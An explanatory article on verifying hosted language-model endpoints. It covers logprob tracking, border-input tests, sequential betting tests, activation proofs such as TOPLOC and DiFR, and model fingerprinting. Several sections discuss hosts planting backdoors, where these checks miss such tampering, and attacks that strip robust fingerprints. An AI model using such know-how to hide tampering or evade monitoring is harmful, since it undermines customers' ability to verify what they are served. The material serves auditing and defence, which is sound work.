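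*Vosti* (2026), a paper on making model serving deterministic, lists further causes of nondeterminism. Servers split long prompts into pieces, reuse stored results from earlier requests and sometimes discard and recompute them. Batch-invariant kernels alone don't guarantee identical outputs, because the rest of the serving software can still give them different inputs. If a host made the whole system deterministic, detecting changes would be easy, since any difference in output would mean that something had changed.

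The variation is usually tiny. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same questions 50 times alongside randomly chosen others, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of processor. About 90% of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation grew with the batch size but was similar across models and processors.

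The variation in probabilities was largest between about 20% and 80%. The scores varied by similar amounts across the range, but the formula that converts them to probabilities is most sensitive in the middle. If there are only two possible tokens, increasing the difference between their scores by 0.05 raises a probability of 50% to 51.2%, but raises one of 99% only to 99.05%.

### Logprob tracking

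The logprobs vary around an average, so a checker can compare averages. Chauvin and colleagues call their method logprob tracking. It works as follows.

1. Send the endpoint the single letter "x" *N* times, asking for one token of output and its logprobs. Repeat this later.
2. Put all the results in a table, with one row per response and one column for each token that appears anywhere. Endpoints return only the likeliest 5 to 20 tokens, so some cells will be empty. Fill each one with the lowest logprob in its row, because the missing token's logprob cannot have been higher than that.
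3. Average each column separately for the earlier and the later responses.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all *m* tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{before}}-\bar a_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

5. Run a permutation test on the 2*N* responses, as in the comparison with a trusted copy, but with *S* in place of the MMD.

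Suppose three tokens had average logprobs of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 last week and have −0.45, −1.36 and −2.38 today. The differences are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03, so *S* is 0.04. If random splits of the same responses typically give 0.01, something has probably changed. If they often give 0.05, the difference is noise.

Logprobs reveal changes in the probability of tokens that the model almost never writes. If a token's probability rises from 0.010% to 0.011%, detecting the change from the text alone would take an enormous sample, but the logprob moves by about 0.1. A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning and quantisation typically alter all the weights, so they affect even answers unrelated to the purpose of the change. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about one percentage point over the shortest.

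To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model, from barely changed to badly damaged. Some versions are trained for 1 to 512 steps, with full fine-tuning or LoRA, on one example per step. The examples are real conversations with GPT-4, which makes these changes realistic and hard to spot. Other versions have random noise added to their weights or a share of their weights removed (pruning). The researchers applied TinyChange to five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed their test prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

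The experiments compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing (the MMD test on longer answers) and with accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each test used ten samples per prompt from each of the two model versions being compared.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
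| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the lead in accuracy over the benchmark questions is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one sample per prompt each hour, so collecting ten new samples per prompt takes ten hours.

Logprob tracking did best on very small changes. It reliably detected pruning that removed a thousandth of the weights, while the algebra questions reliably detected pruning only when it removed about a sixteenth of them, and Model Equality Testing only when it removed half. All three methods struggled to detect the tiny changes that LoRA makes.

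Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter return logprobs, which is the main obstacle to this method. Providers can also make the requests more expensive, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter. Because the method checks only the first token, it would miss a change that only made answers shorter.

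### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for endpoints that return only text. It uses border inputs, on which two tokens tie as the most likely next token.

Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and a small change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so an endpoint that used to give two different answers now almost always gives the same one.

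The researchers proved a general version of this. For small changes, the power of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is how far the change moves the probabilities, and the noise comes from random sampling. With only two tokens in play, their formula reduces to

$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,d^2$$

where *p* is the probability of one token, *T* is the temperature and *d* is how quickly the gap between the two scores moves as the weights change. In a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at 0.25 however low the temperature is. The factor in front of *d*² is then 0.25 at *T* = 1, 25 at *T* = 0.1 and 2,500 at *T* = 0.01, and it keeps growing without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If the scores differ by 1 instead, *p* approaches 100% so fast that the same factor falls from 0.20 at *T* = 1 to 0.005 at *T* = 0.1. On an ordinary prompt, then, lowering the temperature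 hides small changes.

Exact ties are common in practice, although they should almost never happen if scores can take any value. They occur partly because computers round the scores and partly because of the serving noise that makes logprobs vary.

B3IT finds the ties by trial and error. It sends very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. It then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. For each later check, it samples five border inputs three times each.

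Three samples provide little evidence about a single prompt. If two tokens tie exactly, all three answers agree by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. A checker who raised an alarm only when all five prompts gave unanimous answers would have a false-alarm rate of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The rate would be 76% if the checker raised an alarm when at least one prompt did.

The researchers averaged the total variation distance over the five prompts instead of applying a yes-or-no rule to each. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the reference is an even split between two answers, three identical answers are at a distance of 0.5 from it and a two-to-one split is at 0.17.

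On an enlarged version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, running a complete check every hour. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, the best competing method that used only text, reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the change to be detected was a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after trying 2,000 with reasoning turned on for some models. They found the full five on 69%. The study included only endpoints with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so coverage could differ for the most expensive models.

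A border input for one model is hardly more likely than other prompts to be a border input for a different model. The checker therefore has to search separately for each endpoint, and may have to search again after a change. As the temperature falls towards zero, border inputs become rarer in a predictable way, but at exactly zero many endpoints depart from this pattern, which remains unexplained. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, suspects that providers' software treats zero as a special case but says that this should not produce such a jump.

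### How often endpoints change

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking on 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, which were spread very unevenly across providers. The table lists the providers with more than two endpoint-years of data (one endpoint-year is one endpoint tracked for a year).

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
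| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |

OpenAI's endpoints may change occasionally, even though the count for them was zero. If changes arrived at random at a true rate of 0.4 per endpoint per year, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years. The total of 37 counts two changes twice because they appeared on both the free and the paid version of an endpoint.

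Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier changes and report that only xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Nebius and Lambda would not share details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

In the border-input study, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company started sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model of twice the size. Two other changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, affected a DeepSeek model that Together AI had redirected a few days earlier, so those providers may have made a similar swap.

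Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to five. The two studies also covered different endpoints and defined a change differently.

### Thousands of tests a year

Those rules have to be strict because an hourly test runs 8,760 times a year. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it will raise about 88 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changes. Across 189 endpoints that is more than 16,000, compared with about 160 real changes at the rate of 0.86 per endpoint. Even if the test caught every real change, about 99% of its alarms would be false.

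To average only one false alarm per endpoint per year, the checker would need a false-positive rate of about 0.011% per test. A permutation test with 1,000 random splits can't measure *p*-values that small, so the checker would need well over 10,000 splits.

An unchanged endpoint may behave differently over the day, because batches are larger at busy hours and a host may send requests to different machines. This can violate the permutation test's assumption that, if nothing has changed, earlier and later responses are interchangeable. More splits would not solve this problem. *Ventor-QTest* therefore treats an endpoint as a random process whose output distribution can differ from one period to the next. Such an endpoint can be close to the reference on average and still deviate badly in a few periods.

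For this reason, Chauvin and colleagues used thresholds on *S* instead of *p*-values in the logprob field study. Each hour they calculated *S* by comparing the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that token probabilities have changed by a typical factor of about 2.7. This rule excludes nearly all noise, but it loses most of the sensitivity that the method showed on TinyChange.

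Comparing neighbouring periods can also miss gradual changes. If a host changes a model over several weeks, each day may look much like the day before. A fixed reference from the start of tracking, as in B3IT, would reveal the accumulated difference. In the border-input field study, an alarm required the average distance to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least as long. This filters out brief disturbances but delays every alarm by four days.

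Factories have long faced the same choice between false alarms and delay. Their answer is the control chart, which plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. Xie proposes treating deployed language models the same way and traces the approach to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954. Page's method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up small deviations instead of judging each one separately:

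$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)$$

*Z*ₜ is the latest measurement, expressed in standard deviations above normal, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary noise. The checker raises an alarm when the running sum *W*ₜ exceeds a threshold *b*. The allowance keeps bringing the sum back to zero on normal days, but a lasting shift makes it grow.

If a change raises an hourly measurement by one standard deviation, a checker who waits for a single reading above 3 will take about 44 hours on average to notice it. CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *b* = 5 takes about 10. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, both rules give roughly one false alarm a month on an unchanged endpoint. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but detection slower. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement to logprob tracking but did not test it.

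### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

A control chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some newer tests limit the chance of ever raising one, however often the checker looks at the results. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test, based on an idea called testing by betting.

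Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the model has changed. The bets are fair if it hasn't, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above $1. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever becoming rich:

$$P\!\left(\sup_{t} W_t\ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\le\alpha$$

*W*ₜ is the wealth after round *t*, and α is the false-alarm rate the checker will accept. For α = 5%, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches $20. The 5% rate applies to the whole run, whether the checker looks once or every hour for a year.

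In each round, both the original and the current model answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates some behaviour in the answers, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1. If *b* is the original model's score and *b*′ is the current one's, the wealth becomes

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

The function φ determines the bet. A small neural network learns φ from earlier rounds only, because choosing a bet after its results are known would invalidate the test. The tolerance ε sets how large a change the checker will ignore.

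Suppose each answer is either acceptable or not, φ is 0.4 for acceptable answers and 0 for others, and ε is zero. The gambler's wealth then grows by 40% when only the original model's answer is acceptable and shrinks by 40% when only the current model's is. If both models give acceptable answers 90% of the time, gains and losses are equally likely. If the current model's rate has dropped to 70%, gains are almost four times as common as losses, and the wealth typically reaches $20 after about 55 rounds.

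Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to remove their safety training, producing ten altered versions of each. On Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers. False alarms on the unchanged models stayed below 5%. In another experiment, they set the test's tolerance to ignore differences no larger than new sampling settings alone would cause.

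A customer without a copy of the original model would have to save answers from the endpoint on the first day and use a different one in each round. The test also requires a program to score the behaviour in question and hundreds of full answers, compared with 15 tokens for B3IT.

Betting is also slow to detect a change that comes late, because unlucky bets during months of stability can shrink the gambler's wealth, which the gambler then has to win back. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that statisticians have developed related methods, called e-detectors, for changes that happen partway through.

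*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to live endpoints. Every few hours, its Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests and uses a permutation test to compare the first tokens of the answers with those from the first day. It then turns the sequence of *p*-values into e-values, which work like the multipliers on the gambler's wealth. One standard conversion is 1/(2√*p*), which turns a *p*-value of 0.01 into a multiplier of 5. Two such results would give 25, enough for an alarm at the 5% level. Strictly, multiplying them requires each *p*-value to be valid given the earlier ones. That is doubtful here because every comparison uses the same first day, so an unusual first day would distort all the later results.

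In controlled tests, Stability Monitor detected new models, new serving software and 8-bit quantisation at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms.

Results on live endpoints were harder to interpret. In November 2025, the monitor raised an alarm at nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 on DeepInfra's endpoint, but raised none on the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. DeepInfra may have changed its service constantly or spread requests over machines that behaved differently. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't cleanly distinguish a change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable.

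### Cause and importance

An alarm shows that a model's output has changed, but finding the cause requires a closer look at the details or an explanation from the host. One of the 37 changes in the logprob study, on a small model at Chutes, altered only the text of the tokens and left their probabilities unchanged, which suggests a superficial change in how the software splits words. When Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that a machine had failed and it had switched to another hardware provider. At Together AI, the cause was an entirely different model. Chauvin argues that small changes are acceptable but that providers should always disclose them so that customers can check their own uses.

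The size of an alarm is also a poor guide to how much the change matters. Logprob tracking can detect one step of training on one example, which few users would notice. Yet the serving errors at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to the border-input paper. A monitor could also miss such a fault. If 16% of requests went to servers that always gave the same one of two tied answers, an even split would become 58 to 42, far from the collapse to a single answer that B3IT tests for.

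*Ventor-QTest* compared deviations from a trusted reference with performance on real tasks, using seven endpoints. Neither the average deviation nor the most extreme deviations were closely related to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On Terminal-Bench, where an agent works at a command line, endpoints with extreme deviations did worse as the tasks involved more model output. Seven endpoints are too few to be conclusive, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps has more chances to encounter a period of poor output.

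Tracking logprobs can sometimes reveal a newly planted backdoor even when the trigger is unknown, because fine-tuning the backdoor into the served model will probably also shift the logprobs for "x". Richter and colleagues' test is much less likely to detect the change because it scores behaviour, and they say they did not design it for changes as isolated as a backdoor. Neither method can detect a backdoor that was already present when monitoring began.

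After every alarm, Stability Monitor adopts the latest results as its new reference so that it can detect the next change. It then counts the endpoint as stable if it matches this new version, which nobody at the customer's company has approved.

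## Fingerprints that identify a model and fingerprints that reveal tampering

To make sure its comparisons use the version it approved, the company can record an identifying feature of that version. The strictest is a cryptographic hash of the weight file.

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Cryptographers designed it to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash, so a match rules out even a carefully disguised change.

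A hash on a download page gives less protection than one the company recorded itself, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner signed that exact file.

A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Quantising a model produces a file with a different hash, and so does saving the same weights in another format, which doesn't change the model's behaviour. A publisher can sign each official version, but if a host makes its own 4-bit copy, no published hash will match it.

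A match can also mislead, because a backdoored file can have a valid hash and signature. Asking the host for the hash of the file it is serving doesn't help either, because the host could copy the correct hash from the publisher's website while running a different file. The company needs evidence from the computation that produced the answers it receives.

One idea is for the host to hash the model's activations, which the company could recompute on its own copy. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) explain in *TOPLOC* that an exact hash fails here because different processors round the activations slightly differently. Even an honest host's hash might not match, so a check on the computation has to tolerate rounding differences.

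### Replaying a request

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check called Token-DiFR, which replays the host's random choices. A computer's random numbers come from a formula that starts with a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Much serving software uses the seed to generate a noise value *g* for every token in the vocabulary, then picks the token with the highest total:

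$$t=\arg\max_i\,(z_i+T\,g_i)$$

Here *z* is the token's score and *T* is the temperature. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, this method picks each token with exactly the probability that the usual formula gives. Once the seed is fixed, rounding is the only remaining source of randomness.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the noise values are 0.1, 1.3 and −0.4, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1, 2.3 and −0.4, so the approved model writes the second token. A quantised copy might compute scores of 2.2, 0.9 and 0. Its totals are 2.3, 2.2 and −0.4, so it writes the first token. In the checker's totals, the first token is 0.2 below the second, and this gap is the Token-DiFR score. A token that matches the checker's choice scores zero.

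The checker averages the scores over many tokens. It can feed the prompt and the finished answer through the trusted copy in a single pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again token by token.

With an honest host, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Slightly altered models also matched on more than 95% of tokens in many cases, so the check needs a fairly long sample. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. Storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits was subtler and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The hardest change to detect was a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the AUC was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens when the check allowed for honest hosts with different processors. A few thousand tokens were enough when the checker used the same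 hardware and software as the host.

Token-DiFR requires the weights, so a customer of a closed model can't use it. The host also has to accept a seed with each request and disclose how its software turns the seed into noise. At temperature zero the formula has no noise, so no seed is needed, but passing the test then covers only requests at temperature zero.

In November 2025, the researchers used this simpler version to audit five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per host. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit model's, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. Auditors who use replay therefore still need a list of acceptable configurations.

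### Proofs from the host

A more cooperative host can send evidence with its answers. With TOPLOC, the host records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. Ong and colleagues chose the largest because rounding mostly disturbs small values. The host encodes the values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for the full set of activations in Llama 3.1 8B. The checker recomputes the activations on a trusted copy and counts how many of the 128 values differ in size from the host's by more than rounding should cause.

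The test rejects an answer if more than 38 values differ. Across several processors and software versions, no more than 28 values differed in answers produced without tampering. When the researchers added a hidden system prompt, at least 67 differed, even when the prompt was a short instruction to praise tacos. The test also detected every substitution of one model for another, but it is weaker on small changes. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was narrow, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

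Karvonen and colleagues offer a similar method, Activation-DiFR, which compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix. It detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens and sent 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Both methods show that the host ran the right model over the text, but not that the model wrote it.

Secure hardware, the remedy Cai and colleagues suggested, connects the hash to the running service. A processor with a secret key from its manufacturer hashes the software and weights as it loads them, then signs the result. The customer compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved files. The customer has to trust the manufacturer but doesn't need to rerun anything.

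Zero-knowledge proofs need no special processor. The host commits to a set of weights by publishing a short code, much like a hash, and then produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, so the method could in principle work for closed models, but it is slow. One system, zkLLM, takes 986 seconds to prepare the commitment for a single pass through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. A second step takes 803 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues describe this step as generating the proof, while Ong and colleagues describe it as checking the proof. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days for the first step and more than 18 for the second.

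| Check | What the host must do | What the checker needs | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token-DiFR | Accept seeds and disclose its sampling method, or answer at temperature zero | The weights | One pass of the trusted copy over each answer checked |
| TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR | Record activations and send a few bytes per token | The weights | The same, plus changes to the host's software |
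| Secure hardware | Buy it and run the model on it | The approved hash and trust in the chip's maker | About 3% of throughput |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Generate a proof for every token | The host's commitment | Many minutes per token |

### Same origin or same model

Testers can fingerprint a model's answers using only the host's ordinary service. Robust and sensitive fingerprints have nearly opposite purposes. A robust fingerprint is designed to survive later changes, so testers can use it to check whether one model is derived from another. To check whether anything in a model has changed, they use a sensitive fingerprint, which is designed to break.

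Suppose the publisher of the company's model trained it before release to give an unusual reply to each of ten secret prompts. The host later adds a backdoor with a small amount of LoRA training. The publisher sends the ten prompts to the endpoint and gets nine of the expected replies. An unrelated model would be very unlikely to give even two or three, so the publisher correctly concludes that the endpoint serves a descendant of its model.

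The company runs a different test. Before deployment, it used its own copy to find five prompts whose answers are very sensitive to changes in the weights, and recorded the possible first words of each answer. For the third prompt, these were "Yes", "Sure" and "No". The endpoint's answer now begins with "The", so the company correctly concludes that the model has changed. If it had relied on the publisher's robust test, which the tampered endpoint passed, it would have accepted a backdoored model.

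Published results make both outcomes plausible. *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) hid ten such pairs in each of several models, and 94% to 100% of them survived fine-tuning, including LoRA. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) detected light LoRA fine-tuning up to 98.8% of the time with five sensitive prompts. These results come from separate experiments.

Robust fingerprints are mainly useful to publishers who suspect that someone has copied their work. In 2024, Llama3-V turned out to derive from another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper credit. Llama3-V's developers withdrew it after outsiders compared the two models' behaviour, according to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025). A sensitive fingerprint would not have helped, because it would have shown only that the models differed.

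### Natural fingerprints

Some fingerprints are patterns already present in a model's output. LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese published in 2025, uses eight prompts designed to draw out differences in wording and style, and can tell 42 model versions apart. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) used numbers instead, and identified with 92.7% accuracy which of 51 models had written a single list of 294 integers. Classifiers like this one choose from a fixed list of candidates, so if a host uses a model that isn't on the list, the classifier will name the wrong one.

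Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured these habits by asking 165 models for one-word answers to ten simple requests, such as a random number, a favourite colour or a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each of the 40 prompts 30 times. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time.

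To compare two models, Bruckner averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the prompts:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}+\tfrac12\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. If one model always outputs 42 and another outputs 42 and 37 equally often, it is about 0.31.

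Two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and answers from different models 0.46. With the threshold set between them so that the test rejects the right model as often as it accepts a wrong one, both error rates were 7.3% with all 40 prompts and 10.6% with eight. The whole survey cost $34.44. An error rate of 7% is acceptable for a cheap first look, but a company that repeated the test every day on an honest endpoint would get a false alarm about every two weeks.

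The test is less accurate when the reference answers come from another host. The typical distance between two hosts of the same model was 0.23, and the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.88. Ten of the 34 pairs of hosts Bruckner compared were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Those hosts might have swapped the model or used different settings.

A model's natural habits also reveal something about its ancestry. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of only 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model, about as close as two samples from one model. The measurement shows that the answers are alike, and Bruckner does not treat such results as accusations. But one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, because heavy further training had erased its family habits. Bruckner's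 method identified the right family for 59.5% of models, compared with 18.4% for guessing.

LLMPrint searches for habits that will last. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, begin with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and pick two tokens at random. A program then adds a string of tokens after the instruction and keeps adjusting it until the model slightly prefers the first of the pair. Writing *z*₊ and *z*₋ for the two tokens' scores, the program tries to make this quantity small:

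$$\mathcal{L}_u=-\log\sigma(z_+-z_-)+\alpha\,|z_+-z_-|$$

The function σ converts the gap between the two tokens' scores into the probability of the first token, assuming only those two are possible. The first term rewards a preference for that token, and the second penalises a strong preference. With α = 0.4, for example, the minimum is where the first token has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. A slight preference is useful because an unrelated model is unlikely to share it except by chance. The program also pushes every other token's score well below these two, so that later training is less likely to raise a third token to their level.

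A single prompt is weak evidence, since an unrelated model would match about half the time. If a fingerprint had 100 prompts, unrelated models would match on about 50, give or take 5, and a descendant that had kept 80 of the preferences would stand out. In practice, the researchers set the threshold by testing models known to be unrelated. They tested LLMPrint on 463 further-trained versions of five base models and on 230 quantised versions. It recognised most of them, with almost no false matches. The descendants it missed had usually lost a lot of general ability.

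### Embedded fingerprints

A publisher can also train a fingerprint into the model before release, as in the example of the ten secret prompts. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two earlier designs. Instructional Fingerprinting uses eight prompts made of random strings, all with the same secret reply. Scalable Fingerprinting uses 1,024 ordinary questions with unexpected answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany.

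Wang and colleagues chose pairs that look like ordinary facts, such as "MODEL OWNER" paired with "MICROSOFT". They added the pairs by editing one table of weights in each of five or six layers, rather than training the whole model, and calculated the edits to leave the model's other knowledge unchanged. Adding ten pairs to Llama 2 7B took less than two minutes. The pairs' survival rate was 94% to 100% after three rounds of further training on sets of 15,000 to 52,000 examples.

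Other designs have survived less well, and the results depend heavily on the model. *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Instructional Fingerprinting kept all its replies on a Mistral model after fine-tuning on either of two datasets. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that Instructional Fingerprinting lost every reply on two Llama models and kept 12.5% to 87.5% on a Qwen model, depending on the dataset. Zhenhua Xu led both studies, so a difference between laboratories is unlikely to explain the different results.

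KinGuard's own fingerprint is knowledge of two invented families, which the model learns from more than 300 short texts. The publisher checks for it by testing whether the model completes these texts better than others. The reported success rates of 62% to 100% after fine-tuning are AUCs, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates for secret replies. A Llama 2 model with no fingerprint had an AUC of 55%, so 62% is weak evidence.

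Merging is a harder test because it combines the weights of two models with the same structure, and the fingerprinted model may contribute only a small share. A model with the DNF fingerprint gives a secret reply to requests in Shakespearean English that also contain certain words. The table shows the percentage of secret replies that survived two common merging methods, task arithmetic and TIES.

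| Share of the fingerprinted model | Mistral, task arithmetic | Mistral, TIES | Llama 3, task arithmetic | Llama 3, TIES | Falcon3, task arithmetic | Falcon3, TIES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 99 | 100 |
| 50% | 97 | 99 | 87 | 97 | 95 | 100 |
| 40% | 66 | 94 | 1 | 90 | 77 | 100 |
| 30% | 0 | 59 | 0 | 78 | 18 | 100 |
| 10% | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 100 |

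The fingerprint survives merging well as long as the fingerprinted model makes up at least half of the mix. At smaller shares, task arithmetic soon removes it, while TIES weakens it slowly on two of the models and not at all on the third.

These figures cover changes by people who were not trying to remove the fingerprint. Nasery and colleagues tested ten robust schemes against a determined host. They defeated eight completely, including FPEdit, and defeated the other two on 94% and 65% of the secret prompts.

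An embedded fingerprint is a benign backdoor triggered by a secret prompt. A company that scans a downloaded model and finds a trigger with a fixed reply may have found the publisher's mark of ownership, but it can't easily tell because the publisher keeps the prompts secret. Ordinary prompts can also trigger the fingerprint by accident, as 3 of 10,000 did in the DNF study. The survival figures suggest why a company's own fine-tuning may fail to remove a harmful backdoor.

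### Sensitive fingerprints

Sensitive fingerprints began with image classifiers. In 2019, He and colleagues introduced sensitive-sample fingerprinting. They constructed pictures whose labels would change if anyone altered the classifier's weights even slightly. Because an unaltered classifier always gives the same label to the same picture, a single changed label was enough to reveal tampering.

To find such inputs, a checker can measure how strongly the model's output *f* depends on its weights *W*:

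$$S(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\rVert$$

*S* is the size of the gradient, which measures how much the output would change with a tiny change in each weight. The checker starts with any input *x* and adjusts it step by step to increase *S*. Later researchers looked instead for inputs near the boundary between two labels, where a small change alters the label. *SDBF*, a 2025 method for classifiers that return only a label, considered the two kinds of sensitivity together.

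Language models have far more weights, so maximising *S* takes a lot of computation, and they can answer the same prompt differently each time. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems.

For the first, Bai and colleagues searched for prompts that produce large activations just before the model's last layer, which takes much less computation than working with *S* itself. The last layer multiplies its weights by the activations from the layer below, so changing a weight by 0.01 moves a token's score by 0.02 if the activation is 2, and by 0.2 if it is 20. Prompts that produce large activations are therefore sensitive to changes in that layer. Bai and colleagues argued, and confirmed on a small Qwen model, that sensitivity in one layer tends to rise along with sensitivity in the others.

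For the second, they recorded every token the original model might reasonably produce at a chosen position in the answer. A token outside this set counts as evidence of tampering, as "The" did in the example. They also chose prompts whose activations were far apart, so that the prompts would react to different changes.

With five prompts, ESF detected at least 99.2% of the altered models, which included fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored versions. One alarm among the five is enough to flag a model, so if the prompts worked independently, each would need to catch only about 62% of changes (1 − 0.38⁵ ≈ 99.2%). Under the same assumption, the test would wrongly flag an unchanged model almost 5% of the time if each prompt had a 1% chance of producing an output outside the recorded set.

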